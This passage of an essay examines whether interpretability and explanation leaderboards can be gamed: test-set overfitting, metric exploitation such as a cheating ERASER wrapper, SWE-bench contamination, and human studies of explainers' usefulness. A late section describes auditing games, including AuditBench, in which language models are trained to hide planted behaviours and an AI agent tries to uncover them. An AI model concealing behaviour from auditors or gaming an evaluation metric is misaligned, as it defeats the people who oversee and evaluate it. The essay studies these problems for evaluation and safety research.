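| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
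| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

On the familiar tasks, the newer variants match or beat EAP. On the unfamiliar ones with Llama-3.1, they tie with it or do worse. Narrowing could produce this pattern, but so could other causes. The science questions are harder than IOI, and on the smaller models the three methods perform about equally on the unfamiliar tasks. EAP also came out of research on familiar tasks.

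Chatbot Arena provides clearer evidence that training on a benchmark's own kind of data can raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts like those Arena visitors write. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The companies with the most models on the Arena also collect the most of this data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

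### What a private test set can prevent

A private test set mainly prevents overfitting. Entrants to MIB can try as many versions as they like on the public test set, but a version that scores well there by luck is unlikely to do so again on hidden examples. This protection lasts only while entrants get few private scores back. If they could upload freely and see a precise private score each time, they could slowly fit the private set too, which is the problem the Ladder addresses.

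A hidden test set does little about the other three problems. A wrapper would detect altered texts in a hidden set as easily as in a public one. DAS learns to score well on the metric from training examples, and what it learns carries over to new examples of the same task, such as IOI sentences with different names.

Zhou and Shah identify a deeper reason why hiding the test images helps explanation leaderboards less than prediction leaderboards. An image classifier's score depends on a label that the classifier isn't given. A perturbation metric uses only the input, the model and the explanation, and the explainer has access to all three. When a platform runs an entrant's code on a hidden image, the code can delete pixels, score its own explanation and search for a better one before returning it. Only a hidden answer key would prevent this, such as the positions of the tetrominoes in XAI-TRIS,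 and nobody has such a key for an ordinary trained model.

The history of a coding benchmark illustrates both what privacy can fix and what it can't. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects, and a model passes if its code change passes the project's tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons:

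- Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, so the models had seen them in training.
- Many of the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

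The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI picked because its model had difficulty solving them, not the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI sells some of the models that the benchmark ranks, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Keeping the problems private would have prevented the memorisation but not fixed the tests, and it might have made their faults harder for outsiders to find. Memorisation is a smaller danger for explanation leaderboards, because most explainers don't learn from web text. Some of these leaderboards do have a problem much like the faulty tests, because their answer keys mark defensible explanations wrong.

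### The case for keeping leaderboards

Without shared benchmarks, researchers can still tune their methods to a score, and they also choose the dataset, the metric and the competing methods themselves. Readers have no way to find out whether a method was overfit to those choices. A leaderboard at least fixes the choices in advance and applies them to everyone.

Comparisons with shared baselines have repeatedly revealed weak methods, including attention in ERASER's word-deletion test and sparse autoencoders in MIB's comparison with plain neurons. These results are fairly robust to Goodhart's law. Tuning usually raises scores, so excessive tuning is unlikely to explain why a popular method fails to beat a random or trivial baseline.

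Public scores also let others check claims. Because ERASER's data and formulas were public, Hsia and colleagues could measure how much its scores would inflate. Long competition on a fixed test can also be useful. Recht and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence that repeated testing on one set was an effective way to improve image classifiers.

### Which remedy blocks which problem

| Remedy | Overfitting the test set | Exploiting the formula | Training on the metric | Narrowing |
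|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Yes, if entrants see few scores | No | No | No |
| New tasks | Yes | No | No | Yes, while they are new |
| Unseen models | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Several metrics | No | If they differ in kind | If entrants don't train on all of them | No |
| Audits | Partly | Yes | Reveals it | No |

Only new tasks can fully solve narrowing, but they become familiar once researchers start developing methods on them. They also need enough examples to give precise scores. MIB's colour questions were new to the field, but there are only 260 across all the training and test sets.

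Testing on unseen models would catch explainers whose settings suit only the sixteen models in OpenXAI. It would also exclude the ERASER wrapper, as long as the organisers supply the model. It would have no effect on methods that train on the metric, since DAS or a search can run again on the new model. Organisers would also need the entrant's code to run the test.

Adding metrics helps only if they test different things. The wrapper raised both comprehensiveness and sufficiency because both depend on altered texts. An entrant can also optimise for every metric on the list, and Zhou and Shah note that their search could include other metrics in its target. A better approach is to keep at least one measure out of all training, as Zhou and Shah did with the planted words in their experiment, and check whether the leading method still leads on that measure.

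Audits can address problems that no choice of data will solve. A reviewer who reads an entrant's code would probably notice a separate case detector. Selection among many versions is harder to spot because the failed versions do not appear in the final code. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a few private variants at a time, such as three. Explanation leaderboards could at least ask entrants how many versions they tried.

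In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard should publish scores without an audit trail for its benchmark. The trail would include the results of manual checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. His main example is SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro as well and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after five months. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so other people can't recompute scores on the sound ones.

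Such audits take a lot of expert time. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in the SWE-bench Verified audit, and explanation leaderboards usually depend on a few academics. As an easier check, the organisers could submit two entries of their own: an exact explanation of a model simple enough to read, and a deliberate cheat like the ERASER wrapper. If the cheat scored higher, they would know to change the metric before anyone else tuned a method to it.

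## Whether a high rank predicts usefulness

Even a score that nobody has gamed may be weak evidence of whether an explanation helps anyone. People usually want an explanation for a task, such as predicting what a model will do next, finding a bias in it or catching its mistakes. An explanation is useful for a task if people do the task better with it than without.

An explanation can be faithful without being useful. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that a complete list of a model's parameters would be entirely faithful but far too complex to understand. Plausible explanations are not always useful either. If a heat map highlights the object that a person would have looked at, the person may wrongly conclude that the network relies on it too, a mistake that *AttributionLab* (2023) attributes to confirmation bias.

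### A heat map that ignores the model

An experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, separates the three properties. 320 lay participants saw photographs with the label and confidence score that an image classifier had given each one, and decided whether the label was right. Half of them worked on ImageNet photographs and half on dog breeds. Most also saw explanations, always of the same type for a given participant.

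Two of the explanations were heat maps computed from the classifier. Grad-CAM uses the activations and gradients of the classifier's last convolutional layer, and Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the predicted class. A third heat map came from a separate network that finds the most prominent object in any photograph. That network did not use the classifier, so its heat map could match the classifier's reasoning only by coincidence. Other participants saw the three training photographs with the predicted label that were most similar to the one being classified.

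| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three heat maps did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation, a map computed from the model, were significantly less accurate than people who saw the prominent-object map. The prominent-object map looks plausible but has no connection to the model, and it did no measurable harm.

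The classifier had mislabelled two-thirds of these photographs, many of which the researchers had altered to fool it. When they reweighted the unaltered ImageNet photographs to match the normal mix, people with heat maps scored up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence score. People who saw the prominent-object map also scored higher, so knowledge of the model's reasoning can't fully explain the improvement.

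Nguyen and colleagues also tested three automatic scores that measure how well a heat map matches a box that a person drew around the object. Across photographs, the correlation between these scores and participants' accuracy was never above 0.22. This is evidence against scores based on plausibility, but it doesn't directly test ranking, because the researchers compared different photographs explained by the same method.

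The researchers had also planned to include vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because their heat maps were too noisy to help people. All three are on OpenXAI's leaderboard, where a noisy appearance doesn't affect a method's rank.

### Finding a planted bias in Two4Two

Bias is hard to study with photographs because participants already know about the things shown, such as dogs, and nobody knows exactly what the classifier uses. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) therefore generates artificial pictures for human experiments. Each picture shows one of two imaginary animals, Peeky or Stretchy, which are made of eight blocks and differ in how far in or out one pair of legs sits. Researchers can also control the animal's colours, block shape and pose, and can plant a bias by correlating any of these with the animal type. The two animals'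 leg positions overlap slightly, which gives a classifier a reason to learn the bias as well.

In a first study, 30 people looked at a grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's score, with no other explanation. While 83% recognised that the classifier used the leg position, only 43% noticed a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias, so a good explanation method could have helped more people notice them.

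*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) is the main study. It recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. The classifier distinguished two kinds of animal with 96.7% accuracy and had learned biases in colour and block shape. One group saw a grid of sorted pictures. Another saw counterfactuals, in which a picture changes step by step as the classifier's score moves from one animal to the other. The third saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as sets of pictures with highlighted regions that activate the same internal pattern. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

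| Attribute and correct answer | Picture grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall, although they helped people find the colour bias. People who saw concepts did worse than chance. Most of them thought the background mattered and the legs didn't. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighted region often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether its colour or its shape was relevant.

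Counterfactuals did worse than the grid on the background because they changed it slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that the background affected the classifier's predictions. Their inference was reasonable, since changing only the background reversed 2.6% of predictions, compared with 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues found that the background's effect had no consistent direction, which supports calling it irrelevant, but participants had no way to know that relevance was being judged by that standard.

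The study doesn't test OpenXAI's ranking, because that ranking includes neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations. But it does set a minimum standard that leaderboards rarely apply: an explainer should help more than looking at the model's predictions does.

### Predicting the model's answers

Colin and colleagues tested several explainers that appear on leaderboards. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed the screening. Each person studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps from one explainer. The person then had to predict the model's answers for seven new images without any explanation, and repeated the whole cycle for a total of three rounds. Hiding the heat maps during the test matters because people could otherwise infer the prediction from a heat map without having learned anything about the model.

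They measured usefulness as

Utility = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them

and combined the three sessions into one score. For example, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves averaged about 82.5%, and people who had studied no maps averaged 61.6%, for a Utility of 1.34. A control group saw heat maps that ignored the model, in case any heat map at all made people pay more attention.

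There were three tasks. In the first, the model told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. In the second, it classified leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

| Explainer | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
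| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Vanilla gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a significant improvement on huskies and wolves. Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on leaves. No method helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which part of an image the model uses, but not which features of that part it relies on. Highlighting snow makes the model's rule obvious, but highlighting a fox's ear doesn't show which aspect of the ear matters.

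They then compared Utility with each explainer's score on the deletion metric and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the least useful explainers were among the most faithful by this measure. However, the comparison covers only six explainers, and the deletion ranking can change with the value used to replace deleted inputs, so another faithfulness metric might have predicted Utility better.

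The explainers' order of usefulness may also differ between the husky and leaf tasks, in which case no single ranking can predict it for both. In the table, the rank correlation between their Utility on the two tasks is about −0.13, though the differences on leaves are small and partly noise.

Whether a high rank predicts usefulness can also depend on how researchers measure understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared people who saw counterfactual explanations for tabular data with people who saw no explanation. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values improved people's understanding of the model, while those that gave a single value had no significant effect. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how well they could imitate the AI's decisions.

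### Ratings by people and language models

Asking people to rate an explanation is easier than giving them a task. If automatic metrics predicted these ratings, they would at least capture what people find plausible or satisfying. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven common metrics with 167 participants' ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations. Only one metric correlated significantly with overall perceived quality, at 0.307. The correlations for the other six were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

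Some correlations were stronger within a single dataset but didn't hold in others. For example, the diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with satisfaction for explanations about mushrooms but positively for explanations about obesity. Combining metrics didn't reliably help. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could easily have missed moderate relationships.

Human ratings are also expensive, so *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead. GPT-5.4 takes the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user without technical knowledge, and scores each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions: perceived simplicity, clarity, task adequacy, trust calibration, actionability, transparency, faithfulness and interpretability. The main comparison covers SHAP, LIME and three other methods on tabular data.

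To validate the judge, they asked 48 people to rate six explanations of predictions about whether a telecoms customer would leave. For the four explanations that contained only text, the judge's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.693 with the human ones. Four explanations on eight dimensions give 32 average ratings from people and 32 from the judge.

A correlation calculated this way can be high even if the judge and the people disagree about which explanation is better. In this invented example, A and B are two explanations:

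| Dimension | People: A | People: B | Judge: A | Judge: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Faithfulness | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Actionability | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Suppose people prefer method A to method B on every dimension, while the judge always prefers B. The Spearman correlation between their ratings across the six method-dimension pairs can still be 0.83, because both rate the explanations higher for clarity than for actionability. The real judge's average ratings also differ widely between dimensions, from 5.70 for clarity to 2.89 for actionability.

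The correlations within each dimension are therefore more relevant to ranking explainers. They range from 1.00 for perceived simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, but each is based on only four explanations. The correlation for faithfulness is 0.80, which a random ordering of four items would match or exceed one time in six. Fleischhauer and colleagues call these patterns exploratory. The overall figure supports the claim that the judge roughly reproduces people's average ratings for this one customer, but it doesn't establish that the judge can rank explainers as people would.

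Better agreement between people and the judge still wouldn't show that an explanation is faithful. The judge is given the type of model, the prediction, some of the customer's details, the name of the explainer and the explanation, but it can't run the model. If a software bug swapped the SHAP values for contract length and monthly charges, the explanation might read just as well, and people and the judge could agree that it was faithful, because only a test on the model would reveal the mistake.

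The choice of explainer accounts for about 87% of the variation in the judge's faithfulness ratings, and SHAP scores 2.23 points higher than LIME on average. Since the prompt names the explainer, the judge may partly be rating SHAP's reputation. A simple way to test this would be to give the judge random numbers labelled "SHAP".

Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared the ratings with a deletion test, which does run the model. Its correlation with rated faithfulness was −0.127. This result doesn't support the ratings, but it doesn't prove them wrong either, because deletion tests have their own faults. Rated faithfulness correlated much more strongly with stability, at up to 0.749. The researchers warn that this may be partly because SHAP is generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. They recommend using the judge to screen many explanations before a smaller study with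 people.

People's own impressions can mislead them too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants tried to predict a language model's answers to follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanation of its original answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A much larger 2021 study by Bansal and others, as reported in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when those decisions were wrong.

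There is evidence that such explanations contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models predicted other models' behaviour more accurately when given those models' explanations of their own answers. The gain was about 5 percentage points for the strongest predictors and 11 to 12 for weaker ones. People may have failed to use the same kind of information, although differences between the questions could also explain the gap.

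### Finding behaviour planted in a language model

One practical task for researchers who study the internals of language models is to find out whether a model has a hidden behaviour. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have such a behaviour and conceal it, and an investigator tries to find it. A tool is useful if the investigator succeeds more often with it than without it.

*AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models with planted behaviours and an AI agent that investigates them using tools the researchers supply. Some tools that had done well when tested on their own did not improve the agent's performance. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model. The most effective of these used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

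Of these results, this one comes closest to a warning about leaderboards, because a good score in one test did not predict success in a more practical one. But it compares two ways of testing an auditing tool, so it doesn't show whether a method's rank on MIB would predict its usefulness to an auditor. The result may also depend on the agent, since a person or a better agent might use the same information more effectively.

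Planted behaviours have the advantage of a known answer, but they may be unusually easy or hard to find. AuditBench reports that success varied greatly with the training technique. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how much a tool helps an AI agent predict a model's behaviour, and warns that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

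Another practical standard is whether a method beats a simpler one. Sparse autoencoders scored lower than plain neurons on MIB and lower than simpler methods on several SAEBench tasks. These results are a reason to try the simpler method first, but they are also benchmark scores, so they can't show whether benchmark rank predicts success elsewhere.

### Testing the rank itself

None of these human studies tested whether a public leaderboard's ranking held on a practical task. OpenXAI would be a good place to start because its models and explainers are public. Participants could study loan applicants, the model's decisions and one explainer's output, then predict the decisions for new applicants without help. One group would see no explanation, and another would see the random baseline's output.

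Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explainer on one task at about $50. At that rate, testing OpenXAI's six explainers, its random baseline and a group with no explanation on one task would cost about $400, so cost need not prevent such a study.

The small number of explainers is a bigger problem. With seven entries, including the random baseline, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A single experiment could therefore detect only a very close match between leaderboard rank and usefulness. Researchers would need more explainers. They would also need several tasks, because the most useful explainer on the husky task was not the most useful on the leaf task.

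The tasks also need to leave room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much explanations could improve people's decisions and finds that this varies widely between tasks. If people can already predict the loan model's decisions from an applicant's income and debts, even a perfect explainer will appear useless. Researchers can check for this before comparing explainers by running a pilot study without explanations, like the first Two4Two experiment.
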